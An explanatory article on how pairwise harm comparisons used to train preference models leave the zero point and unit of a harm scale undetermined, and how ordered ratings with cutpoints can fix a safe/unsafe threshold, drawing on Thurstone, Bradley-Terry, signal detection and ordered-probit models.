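# Recovering absolute harm thresholds from comparative human judgements

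## Harm comparisons, harm scores and cutoffs

A harm comparison is a person's judgement that one of two texts is more harmful than the other. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect many of these judgements and train a second model on them. This *preference model*, often called a reward model, gives each response a numerical score, which developers can use to rank responses by harm. The ranking is enough to choose the better of two responses, but developers often also need to decide whether either one is safe, and the ranking may not be enough for that.

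Psychologists were turning comparisons into scales in the 1920s, and the formula behind most preference models dates from 1952.

### From comparisons to scores

A *prompt* is the text a user sends to a language model, and a *response* is the text that comes back. In *pairwise annotation*, a person called the *rater* reads one prompt with two responses and says which response has more of some quality. In *SHARD* (2026), a study of safety training, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw two responses to each of 50 prompts and picked the more harmless one or chose "tie". In other interfaces, raters also say how strong their preference is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point version with a tie in the middle and an eight-point version without one. Developers usually reduce the answers to A or B before training.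 Lambert warns that the winning response is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that each response has a position on an unobserved line, the *harm scale*. Write s(A) for the position of response A, with higher numbers for more harm. Then

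P(A judged more harmful than B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The probability that a rater judges A more harmful than B is the logistic function, σ, of A's score minus B's. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, a difference of 2 gives 88 percent and a difference of 4 gives 98 percent. Under this model, raters can disagree, and they do so most often when two responses have similar scores.

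The preference model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs s. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and the software then learned using the fitted scores as its reward. The researchers allowed for a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. They also shifted the scores to average zero, noting that the learning problem does not determine where the scores sit on the scale. That indeterminacy mattered little for their purposes, but it is the main obstacle to setting a cutoff.

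Suppose one user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and another asks how to slip a sedative into someone's drink. Raters compare three answers to each prompt with one another, but never compare answers across prompts. If their choices split in the same proportions for both prompts, the preference model can give both sets of answers the same scores.

| Prompt | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
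|---|---|---|---|
| Wine stain | Recommends bleach, which may spoil the colour | Recommends hot water, which may set the stain | Recommends cold water and soap |
| Sedative in a drink | Names a drug and a dose | Names a drug but no dose | Suggests only how to distract the victim |

No safety team would worry about any of the stain answers, but every sedative answer helps a poisoner. The formula fits both trios equally well because it contains only differences between scores. A cutoff of 1.5 blocks the bleach tip but allows two of the three sedative answers, and a cutoff below 0 blocks all the sedative answers but also all the laundry advice. A real network takes the prompt as an input and might score the two trios far apart, but these comparisons would not make it do so.

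### Uses that need a cutoff

A developer who filters outputs has to release or block each response without comparing it to others, which requires a harm score and a cutoff. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests language models as mental-health counsellors, uses a model to grade how harmful each reply is and counts grades of 2 or more as harmful.

Training can also require a numerical harm score. A developer may want the most helpful model whose harm stays under a limit, but a ranking does not show where that limit lies. Safe RLHF, a well-known method for training under such a limit, therefore needs a harm score with a meaningful zero point.

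A cutoff is perhaps most clearly needed when every candidate response is bad. Many systems use best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses to a prompt, scores them all and shows the user the best. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that the best of N may just be the least bad. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32, even though extra candidates are meant to improve the answer. For the sedative prompt, best-of-N on harm scores alone would show the user the tips on distracting the victim. A customer-service chatbot with a working cutoff could detect that no candidate is good enough and pass the question to a person.

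### Three meanings of "threshold"

People use the word "threshold" for three different things, and these can differ for the same response. Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much paracetamol is dangerous, and the response states the amount that damages the liver and gives the number of a poison helpline. Suppose also that the response sits at 1.2 on the harm scale and that the model's score is also 1.2.

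A nurse rates the response safe and would call a response unsafe only at a score of 2.0 or higher, which is the *rater's threshold*. The pharmacy's guideline forbids stating toxic doses to anonymous customers, which puts the *policy line* at 1.0, below the response's score. The engineers have had complaints about overblocking, so they set the filter to block only scores above 1.5, the *decision cutoff*. The response therefore violates the guideline, even though the nurse calls it safe and the filter lets it through. The nurse's threshold is separate from the other two, so retraining the nurse would not move the cutoff, and rewriting the guideline would not move the nurse's threshold.

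Such differences appear in real data. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four raters ranked categories of harm almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Comparisons between categories would have shown near-perfect agreement without revealing this difference. When asked to label individual responses as harmful or safe, raters agreed only moderately better than chance, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

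Automated systems can also disagree with human raters. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people re-examined 76 responses that an automated judge had labelled unsafe and called 11.33 percent of them safe. The paper attributes this to the judge's stricter boundary between safe and unsafe, though some of the disagreement may be ordinary rater error. A developer who wants the system to match a policy still has to check it against that policy, because the judge and the raters may both apply different standards from the policy's.

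### Are comparisons more consistent than ratings?

Asking raters directly whether a response is safe seems simpler than asking them to compare responses. Reviewers for OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) saw two responses side by side but scored each one separately, from 0 for unsafe to 3 for safe. Comparisons are still the common practice for training data, though. The usual justification goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores" but gave no figures for human consistency. They also ran an experiment testing comparisons against scores, but a program supplied both, so the results are evidence about how easily a model fits the two kinds of data, not about how people behave.

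In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings, five specialists to each of three genres, once by scoring each painting from 1 to 5 and once by comparing pairs. The specialists used the scale very differently, with average scores from 2.30 to 3.65. Their rankings agreed better when built from comparisons than from scores (0.795 against 0.697 on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings). Comparisons also agreed better at the level of single judgements, so the advantage is not due only to each comparative ranking pooling some 24 comparisons per painting while the other uses a single score. With the scores converted into the choices they imply on the same pairs, agreement beyond chance was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. Comparing took 108 hours and rating took 7, and the researchers still needed the ratings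 to place the ranking on the 1-to-5 scale.

Studies of other material also support using comparisons. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) tested a variant in which raters see four items and pick the two extremes. For judging how positive or negative terms are, it gave more reliable results than a rating scale with the same number of annotations. *Ruddit* (2021) applied this variant to the offensiveness of Reddit comments, which is closer to harm. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged image captions faster and more consistently when comparing than when rating.

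How much comparing helps seems to depend on the raters' task. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, gave professional translators three tasks: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and saying which of two translations was better. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 again means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

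| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marking errors, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Saying which is better | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Most of the gain over single-text marking came from having translators look for specific faults in both texts at once. Simply asking which text was better, the question most like preference annotation, barely helped.

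Raters can also agree for the wrong reasons. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed AI-written legal work that the researchers had generated at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order 66.9 percent of the time and took a median of 1.9 minutes each, while their scores against a detailed rubric matched it 54.2 percent of the time and took 4.7 minutes. But the better drafts also tended to be longer. After collecting 300 more comparisons with the lengths reversed, the researchers estimated that about 66 percent of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. By a rough calculation, removing that share lowers the comparisons' accuracy to about 56 percent, slightly above the rubric's. The researchers caution that length may be part of quality in legal work. Similarly, a longer dangerous answer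 may contain more usable detail, or may only look worse. Language models used in place of human raters have a related weakness. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that assertive or long-winded answers swayed their pairwise verdicts more than their absolute scores.

A person may not give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. When the first preference had been slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 cases, not far from chance. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between chatbot responses and then had to justify their choices. In 200 cases the justification page secretly displayed the response they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps.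 Someone who misses a swap might still choose the same way again, so this is weaker evidence of inconsistency, but it does suggest that many choices have little basis.

Absolute harm ratings can also be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed two datasets, including *PluriHarms* (2026), which holds 15,000 harm ratings by 100 people on 150 prompts that deliberately include contested cases. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. When people re-annotated an existing safety dataset for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), 27.5 percent of prompts switched between safe and harmful. Raters in that study mostly differed by only one step on a four-point scale, but one step across the middle of the scale is enough to change a rating from safe to harmful.

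Comparisons and single ratings may not put responses in the same order. Raters for *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) scored responses from 1 to 7, one at a time in one condition and side by side in another. The two sets of scores were inconsistent in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. The paper suggests that people attend to different qualities when they can see a second response. A developer who takes the order from comparisons and the safe/unsafe line from single ratings may therefore be combining inconsistent measurements.

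Comparisons probably yield a somewhat more consistent order than scores do, though the matched experiments used paintings, translations and legal drafts, and should be repeated on harmful responses. This advantage applies only to ordering. A developer who wants a cutoff from such data also needs to know whether the threshold is *identifiable*, meaning that no two different values of it would produce the same distribution of answers. The developer also needs to know whether the threshold is stable between raters and for the same rater on different occasions, and whether a cutoff that works on the prompts in the data also works on new ones.

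## What pairwise comparisons determine and what they leave open

Bradley-Terry uses only the differences between scores, so anything that cancels when one score is subtracted from another does not affect the raters' choices. An older, more general theory lets us work out what cancels and what remains.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

A person may judge one handwriting sample better than another on Monday and worse on Tuesday. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory of measurement on this inconsistency in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In his theory, each item has a *mean*, the position on the scale where people typically perceive it, and a *spread*, the standard deviation of their perceptions around that position. A person comparing two items perceives each with some error and picks whichever seems greater at that moment.

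For harm, let s(A) be the mean of response A, w(A) its spread, and r the correlation between the errors on the two responses. The law of comparative judgement is then

P(A judged more harmful than B) = Φ( (s(A) − s(B)) / √(w(A)² + w(B)² − 2·r·w(A)·w(B)) )

The numerator is the difference between the means, and the denominator is the spread of the difference between the two perceptions. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns 0 into 50 percent and 1 into 84 percent.

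Thurstone soon applied the method to the seriousness of offences, which is close to harm. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, 266 students at the University of Chicago saw 19 offences in all 171 possible pairs and underlined the more serious one in each. Seduction had a mean of 2.273 and a spread of 0.438, and forgery had a mean of 1.562 and a spread of 0.613. With r at zero, the difference between the means, 0.711, divided by its spread, 0.753, is 0.94. The predicted share of students who would call seduction worse is therefore Φ(0.94), or 83 percent, and the actual share was 82 percent. Other pairs fitted less well, with occasional errors of 8 or 9 percentage points.

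To keep all the values positive, Thurstone placed zero at vagrancy, the offence the students judged least serious. If he had left vagrancy off the list, zero would have moved to another offence. The students also had no way to say that vagrancy was no offence at all, because the instructions told them to underline one item even when both seemed "equally inoffensive".

The full law has too many unknowns to solve, because every pair may have its own correlation. Thurstone therefore described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, the errors are uncorrelated and all spreads are equal. The denominator becomes √2 times the common spread, and taking that spread as the unit of measurement leaves

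P(A judged more harmful than B) = Φ( (s(A) − s(B)) / √2 )

If the errors follow a double exponential distribution instead of a normal one, their difference follows the logistic curve, so σ replaces Φ and the result is the Bradley-Terry model. The choice between the two curves hardly matters in practice because their predictions differ by at most 0.02 (Brown, 2016, *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires*). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a broader probabilistic model of rewards.

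Assuming that the spreads are equal is a stronger assumption. Thurstone wanted researchers to test it before relying on it, and in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* he offered a criterion for deciding whether data support it. A developer who fits Bradley-Terry makes this assumption automatically, even though raters may agree closely about a poison recipe and disagree widely about a dark joke.

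### Three changes that no comparison can detect

It is easy to construct two sets of scores that give the same probability for every comparison that raters make, and no amount of data can distinguish between them.

Start by adding the same number c to every score. For any two responses,

(s(A) + c) − (s(B) + c) = s(A) − s(B)

Adding a constant c to every harm score leaves every comparison probability unchanged because the c cancels. A cutoff of t on the old scores blocks the same responses as a cutoff of t + c on the new ones. Since c can be any number, the comparisons alone cannot determine the cutoff, and the zero point of the harm scale is a convention. Thurstone wrote in 1927 that "the origin of the psychological scale is arbitrary". He set the zero at vagrancy, while *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero.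 Both rules give every item a definite score without adding any information about harm.

Preference data for language models allow more freedom still, because raters usually compare answers to the same prompt. Write s(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x, and add a different constant c(x) for each prompt:

(s(x, A) + c(x)) − (s(x, B) + c(x)) = s(x, A) − s(x, B)

The constant c(x) is a *prompt offset*. A dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves 10,000 offsets undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that nobody should read a preference model's raw score as an absolute value. Comparing answers across two prompts would constrain the difference between their offsets, but adding the same constant to every score would leave every comparison unchanged.

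The wine-stain and sedative prompts show how much room this leaves. Each column below is a possible set of scores for the six answers.

| Response | As fitted | Stain answers −5, sedative answers +5 | Stain answers +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | 2 | −3 | 12 |
| Hot water | 1 | −4 | 11 |
| Cold water and soap | 0 | −5 | 10 |
| Drug and dose | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Drug, no dose | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Distracting the victim | 0 | 5 | 0 |

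In every column, neighbouring answers to a prompt differ by 1 and the top and bottom answers differ by 2, so the predicted choice probabilities are the same: 0.73 for neighbours and 0.88 for the extremes. The middle column puts all the safe answers below zero and all the unsafe ones above it, which is what a safety team would want. In the last column, every laundry tip scores as more harmful than every poisoning tip. If raters compare answers only within each prompt, their choices give no reason to prefer one column to another.

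The remaining change appears once spreads are free to vary. Multiply every mean and every spread by the same positive number k:

(k·s(A) − k·s(B)) / √(k²·w(A)² + k²·w(B)² − 2·r·k²·w(A)·w(B)) = (s(A) − s(B)) / √(w(A)² + w(B)² − 2·r·w(A)·w(B))

A factor of k comes out of the root and cancels with the one in the numerator, so the *unit*, the size of one step on the scale, is as arbitrary as the origin. Equal percentages also do not imply equal distances. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, three specimens A, B and C have spreads that grow by a factor of 1.5 from each to the next, and the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. People still judge C better than B as often as they judge B better than A, 71 percent of the time.

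Bradley-Terry fixes the spread of the noise in raters' perceptions, so differences in noise show up as differences in score. Suppose 73% of hurried raters judge bleach to be worse advice than hot water. Among careful raters whose perceptions vary half as much, 88% would. The fitted gap between the same two answers would then be 1 for the hurried raters and 2 for the careful ones, so a cutoff chosen on one group's scores could not be applied directly to the other's. Setting both the origin and the unit takes two fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale.

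If the spreads are equal, pairwise comparisons determine the order of the responses to each prompt and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Comparisons can also show how spreads differ. Thurstone counted the unknowns for a case with slightly unequal spreads, in which four specimens give six pairs. One specimen sets the origin and the unit, which leaves six unknowns, the means and spreads of the other three.

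### The same cancellation in signal detection theory

Signal detection theory separates two things that affect whether a person reports a faint tone. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the person's average impressions of tone and of silence, relative to the spread of those impressions. The *criterion* is how strong an impression must be before the person reports a tone. When a rater labels single responses as safe or unsafe, the criterion is the rater's threshold for calling a response unsafe.

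Suppose a rater's impressions of harm are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and average 0 for harmless responses and 1.5 for harmful ones. A rater with threshold t labels as unsafe a share Φ(1.5 − t) of the harmful responses and Φ(−t) of the harmless ones. In a *two-alternative forced choice*, the rater sees one response of each kind and picks the more harmful one correctly with probability Φ(1.5/√2).

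| Rater's threshold | Harmful responses called unsafe | Harmless responses called unsafe | Correct choices between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 7% | 86% |

The last column is Case V again, and its formula does not contain t. Experimenters often choose this task because they want to measure sensitivity without the criterion affecting the result, but a developer looking for a cutoff needs to measure the criterion itself.

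Forced choices can have their own bias, such as a habit of picking the response on the left. Researchers can detect this habit by swapping the responses' positions. But the habit shifts the perceived difference between the responses, so measuring it doesn't show where the rater would draw the line between safe and unsafe.

### More data, more raters and richer answers

A developer trying to find the missing origin could collect more comparisons or more detailed ones. The table shows what each kind of extra data adds.

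| Extra data | Unit | Spread | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| More comparisons | No | More precise relative spreads | No |
| More raters | No | Which raters are noisier | No |
| Strength of preference | Only relative to what raters call "much more harmful" | Yes, relative to the same step | No |
| Ties | Only relative to the smallest difference raters report | Yes, relative to the same step | No |
| Response times | Only relative to noise per second | Helps separate hard choices from hasty ones | No |

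More comparisons make the estimated percentages more accurate. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, calculates that 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate a rate of agreement to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, and 4,612 pairs to within 2 points. For the stain and sedative answers, the estimates would approach 0.73 and 0.88 for both prompts. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), ideal training recovers the true choice probabilities for the pairs in the data if some set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce them, and otherwise finds the closest approximation. Even in the ideal case, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine that constant.

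Hiring more raters does not prevent this cancellation. If one rater sees every response as b points worse than the average rater does, that rater perceives s(A) + b and s(B) + b, and b disappears from the difference. Brown counts this among the advantages of comparisons, because it removes the effect of lenient and strict raters. It also explains how the raters in *DisaBench* could agree on the order of harms but not on their level. Extra raters do add information about noise, since a careless rater's choices lie closer to 50-50. Pooling raters requires some caution, because Thurstone thought it safe to assume a normal distribution of perceptions only if the group was not "split in some curious way", and people judging political or sexual content may well be split.

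Strength-of-preference answers are more informative than plain choices. *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (Bürkner, 2022) models them with cutpoints on the perceived difference, so that a rater answers "slightly more harmful" when the difference is small and "much more harmful" when it passes some higher value. If the mean perceived harm of two responses differs by 0.61 and the difference has a spread of 1, raters pick the more harmful response 73 percent of the time. The percentage is the same for a pair where both numbers are twice as large, so plain choices cannot distinguish the two pairs. But if "much more harmful" means a difference above 2, raters give that answer 8 percent of the time for the first pair and 35 percent for the second. Provided raters use the same cutpoint for both pairs, these answers separate the size of the mean difference from the noise.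 However, a cutpoint on the difference between two responses is not a threshold for either response, because a rater can find one much worse than the other even when both are harmless.

Ties work similarly. In Rao and Kupper's extension of Bradley-Terry, the probability of choosing A as more harmful falls to σ(s(A) − s(B) − δ), where a larger δ means more ties. With δ at 0.5, two responses with equal scores tie about a quarter of the time, whether both are harmless or both are lethal. In simulations for *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision could still considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. They distinguish indifference (saving an old sandwich or a plastic bag) from conflict (saving one's mother or a thousand strangers). A harm interface could split its tie button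 into "both fine" and "both unacceptable", but raters who used those buttons would be making absolute judgements.

Response times add evidence about how difficult a choice was. In the standard diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence at an average rate proportional to s(A) − s(B) and answers when the total reaches a bound. Raters are inconsistent both when their bound is low and when the two responses are very similar in harm, but they answer quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so timing can help separate haste from difficulty. Under this model, response times still depend only on the difference in harm, not its absolute level. Raters might answer faster when both responses are alarming, which would give some information about absolute harm, but a developer would need responses of known harm to learn that relationship.

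Comparisons can determine an origin if we assume that the noise in responses depends on absolute harm. Suppose the spread of responses to a specimen is proportional to the specimen's distance from a true zero. In the example with three specimens, whose spreads are in the ratio 1 to 1.5 to 2.25, this would place A, B and C at 2, 3 and 4.5 in units of A's spread. The evidence for this placement would be weak, because a model with equal spreads predicts the same 71 percent for neighbouring specimens and only a slightly different result for C against A, 86.6 percent instead of 84.5. The zero is also the point where noise vanishes, which need not be the threshold that raters use or a policy sets.

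### Why forced-choice personality tests can recover absolute scores

Psychologists have recovered absolute scores from comparisons, but the scores describe people, not the items compared. A forced-choice personality test asks which of several statements describes the test taker best, for example "I manage to relax easily" or "I am careful over detail". This prevents people from agreeing with every flattering statement. In *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012) explain that under traditional scoring, each block of statements adds the same number of points, so every person ends up with the same total across all traits. Such scores, called *ipsative*, can't distinguish someone high on every trait from someone low on every trait.

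*Thurstonian item response models* replace the points with a model of how people choose. Statement i has a certain appeal to person j:

appeal(i, j) = m(i) + λ(i)·θ(j) + error

Here m(i) is the statement's average appeal, θ(j) is the person's level of the trait, and the *loading* λ(i) is how strongly the trait affects the appeal. For two statements i and k about the same trait, the expected difference is

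m(i) − m(k) + (λ(i) − λ(k))·θ(j)

The trait level drops out of the difference only if the loadings are equal. Brown's examples for orderliness include "I keep my paperwork in order" and "My paperwork is always in disarray". If their loadings are 1 and −1, the difference contains 2·θ(j), and a tidy person will tend to choose the first statement. With several traits, the test needs enough pairs with suitably different loadings to solve for all the trait levels. This is impossible, for instance, when all statements within each block have the same loading.

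Unequal loadings alone do not determine the origin, because adding c to everyone's trait level and subtracting λ(i)·c from each m(i) leaves every choice probability unchanged. The models set the origin by assuming that trait levels in the population follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A person's score is therefore absolute in that it does not depend on their other traits, but its zero point is the trait level of the average test taker. Jansen and Schulze (2023, *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*) stress that the parameters remain relative because researchers could have chosen other constraints.

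The recovery can also be imprecise. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, simulated tests in which a higher trait level made every statement more appealing. They checked how well the models recovered each person's average across traits, which ipsative scores lose. Even with 30 traits and high loadings, the correlation with the true averages did not exceed 0.85. Under realistic conditions, the margin of error for an average person covered 63 percent of the population.

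Mixing statements that point in opposite directions gives much better estimates in simulations. Bürkner warns that in hiring tests, applicants will choose the more flattering statement whatever their personality. Jansen and Schulze go further and call the models for blocks of statements highly problematic and biased. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares are more optimistic, and their view is mathematically sound when people answer honestly and the loadings differ enough. The researchers disagree mostly about how often real tests meet those conditions.

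When raters compare responses for harm, the responses correspond to the *statements* in a personality test, and comparisons alone don't identify the zero point of the statements' appeal. Brown credits this result to Ulf Böckenholt, whose remedies add other information. A model fitted only to comparisons might show that one rater is unusually sensitive to drug-related content, but it would not locate the line between safe and unsafe.

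A developer could try to adapt the method by treating a prompt's danger as the trait. Suppose a response's harm equals the prompt's danger multiplied by the response's level of detail, which serves as the loading. Detailed and vague responses would then differ more in harm on dangerous prompts, so lopsided choices would be a sign of danger. But the developer would need to know the loadings. Personality researchers can estimate them only because many people answer the same statements, whereas each prompt usually has its own responses. The wine-stain and sedative prompts also violate the assumption about harm. Raters split 73 to 27 and 88 to 12 on both prompts, so if both trios of responses had the same loadings, the model would rate removing a stain and drugging someone's drink as equally dangerous.

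## How ordered ratings place cutpoints on the harm scale

A rater who labels one response at a time judges it against a personal standard rather than against another response. If every response became more harmful by the same amount, no comparison between them could detect the change, but the rater would label more of them "unsafe". Psychologists have a model for estimating the overall level of harm from such ratings.

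### From perception to rating

Suppose a rater can answer "clearly safe", "probably safe", "probably unsafe" or "clearly unsafe". In an *ordered-response model*, three cutpoints divide the harm scale into four intervals, one for each answer. The rater perceives the harm of a response with some error, as in Thurstone's theory, and gives the answer for the interval that contains the perceived harm. The middle cutpoint is the rater's threshold. Greene and Hensher's *Modeling Ordered Choices* describes film ratings in the same way. A viewer's liking for a film can take any value and has no natural unit, but the viewer reports only a whole number from one to five.

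Let perceptions of response A be normally distributed around s(A) with spread w(A), and let c(k) be the cutpoint at the upper end of category k. Then

P(A receives rating k) = Φ( (c(k) − s(A)) / w(A) ) − Φ( (c(k−1) − s(A)) / w(A) )

The first term is the share of perceptions below the category's upper end, and subtracting the second removes those below its lower end. The lowest category has no lower end, so its second term is 0, and the highest has no upper end, so its first term is 1. If all responses have the same spread, this is the *ordered probit* model, which SAS's *Ordinal Discrete Choice Modeling* credits to McKelvey and Zavoina (1975).

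If the cutpoints are at 1, 2 and 3, and a response has mean 2.5 and spread 1, the formula gives 7 percent "clearly safe", 24 percent "probably safe", 38 percent "probably unsafe" and 31 percent "clearly unsafe". The mean is above the threshold of 2, so more than half the answers, 69 percent, are on the unsafe side.

The ordered probit has an older and more general relative, the *law of categorical judgement*, which the psychologist Warren Torgerson sets out in the encyclopedia article *Scaling*. Torgerson lets the cutpoints vary from one judgement to the next, just as perceptions do:

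P(A falls below cutpoint k) = Φ( (c(k) − s(A)) / √(w(A)² + v(k)² − 2·r·w(A)·v(k)) )

Here c(k) is the cutpoint's average position, v(k) is its spread, and r is the correlation between the two errors. The equation is Thurstone's law of comparative judgement with a cutpoint in place of the second response. Torgerson calls it "too general to be of more than academic interest", because each response-cutpoint pair may have its own correlation. Researchers usually assume that the cutpoints stay fixed, and often that all responses have equal spreads.

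The number of answer categories a developer needs depends on these assumptions. The following count is for ten responses, with one origin and one unit set by convention.

| Cutpoints | Percentages observed | Unknowns, each response with its own spread | Unknowns, equal spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safe/unsafe) | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | 30 | 21 | 12 |

Safe/unsafe labels can show how far each response is from the threshold only if the responses have equal spreads. Without that assumption, the labels still show which side of the threshold each mean is on, since the mean is above the threshold exactly when more than half the labels are "unsafe". A second cutpoint makes it possible to estimate the spreads, and a third leaves some data for testing the model.

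Suppes and Zinnes describe such a test in *Basic Measurement Theory* (1963). For each response, a researcher finds the percentage of answers below each cutpoint and converts it to a z-score, the value at which Φ gives that percentage. If perceptions are normal and the cutpoints are fixed, the z-scores of any two responses lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. The response in the example has z-scores of −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. A second response, with mean 1 and spread 2, has z-scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, each equal to half the first response's corresponding z-score plus 0.75.

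Loudness judgements have passed tests of this kind. In *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, Kornbrot (1978) had two students sort eight sounds into eight categories and found no significant departure from the Thurstone model. Harm is more complicated than loudness, and the straight-line test can miss an important failure. If raters move all their cutpoints up by 1 for medical prompts, the points still fall on a line, because the data are the same as if medical responses were less harmful by 1.

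### Why the choice of origin and unit is harmless

Ratings do not give the harm scale a natural zero, so programs set it in different places. Stata's *Ordered logistic and probit models* explains that the economist William Greene sets the first cutpoint to zero, whereas Stata lets that cutpoint vary and sets a constant in the score to zero. Both versions give the same probabilities, as do all the rows below, which describe the response from the earlier example.

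| Convention | Mean | Spread | Cutpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| First cutpoint at 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Threshold at 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Threshold at 0, unit ten times smaller | 5 | 10 | −10, 0, 10 |

In every row, the response lies half a spread above the threshold. With ratings, the threshold shifts with the scores, so a decision cutoff placed at the threshold blocks the same responses under any convention. Comparisons do not fix the origin either, but with comparisons alone the developer does not know where the threshold lies after a shift.

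Under Suppes and Zinnes's general rule, a numerical statement is meaningful if every permissible change of scale leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. "Today's temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's" is not meaningful, because 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit have that ratio but the same temperatures in Celsius do not. "This response has a harm score of 2.5" is not meaningful either unless someone also states the cutpoints, but "This response is above the threshold" is.

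Ratings can also reveal the prompt offsets that comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined. In the wine-stain and sedative example, the comparisons were consistent with a score of 2 for both the bleach tip and the answer naming a drug and a dose. With a threshold of 0 and a spread of 1, raters would call an answer with that score unsafe 98 percent of the time. If they almost never call the bleach tip unsafe, its score must be far lower. This inference holds only if raters use the same cutpoints for both prompts.

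To fix the origin of the harm scale, the cutpoints have to apply to single responses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also uses ordinal regression (a general name for models of ordered answers), but its categories, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", measure how strongly one response is preferred to another, so they don't fix the origin.

### Raters with personal cutpoints

So far all raters have shared one set of cutpoints. Greene and Hensher give every viewer a separate set, and safety raters probably need the same treatment: the *DisaBench* raters agreed almost perfectly on the order of harms but had very different median ratings. Write t(i) for the threshold of rater i, and set all spreads to 1:

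P(rater i calls A unsafe) = Φ( s(A) − t(i) )

Adding the same number to t(i) and to the harm of every response that the rater sees does not change the predicted ratings. One rater's ratings therefore identify only the distance between each response's harm and that rater's threshold.

Suppose a nurse calls 69 percent of one batch of responses unsafe, and a pharmacist calls 31 percent of a different batch unsafe. For simplicity, assume the responses within each batch are equally harmful. The nurse's batch then lies 0.5 above the nurse's threshold, and the pharmacist's lies 0.5 below the pharmacist's. The nurse's batch may be more harmful by 1, the nurse's threshold may be lower by 1, or both may differ by amounts that add up to 1. More ratings of the same batches would not show which of these is true.

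Now both people rate a third batch. The nurse calls 84 percent of it unsafe, and the pharmacist calls 50 percent unsafe. The batch is one unit above the nurse's threshold and at the pharmacist's, so the thresholds differ by one unit. This fully explains the difference between the first two batches' ratings, so those batches must be equally harmful.

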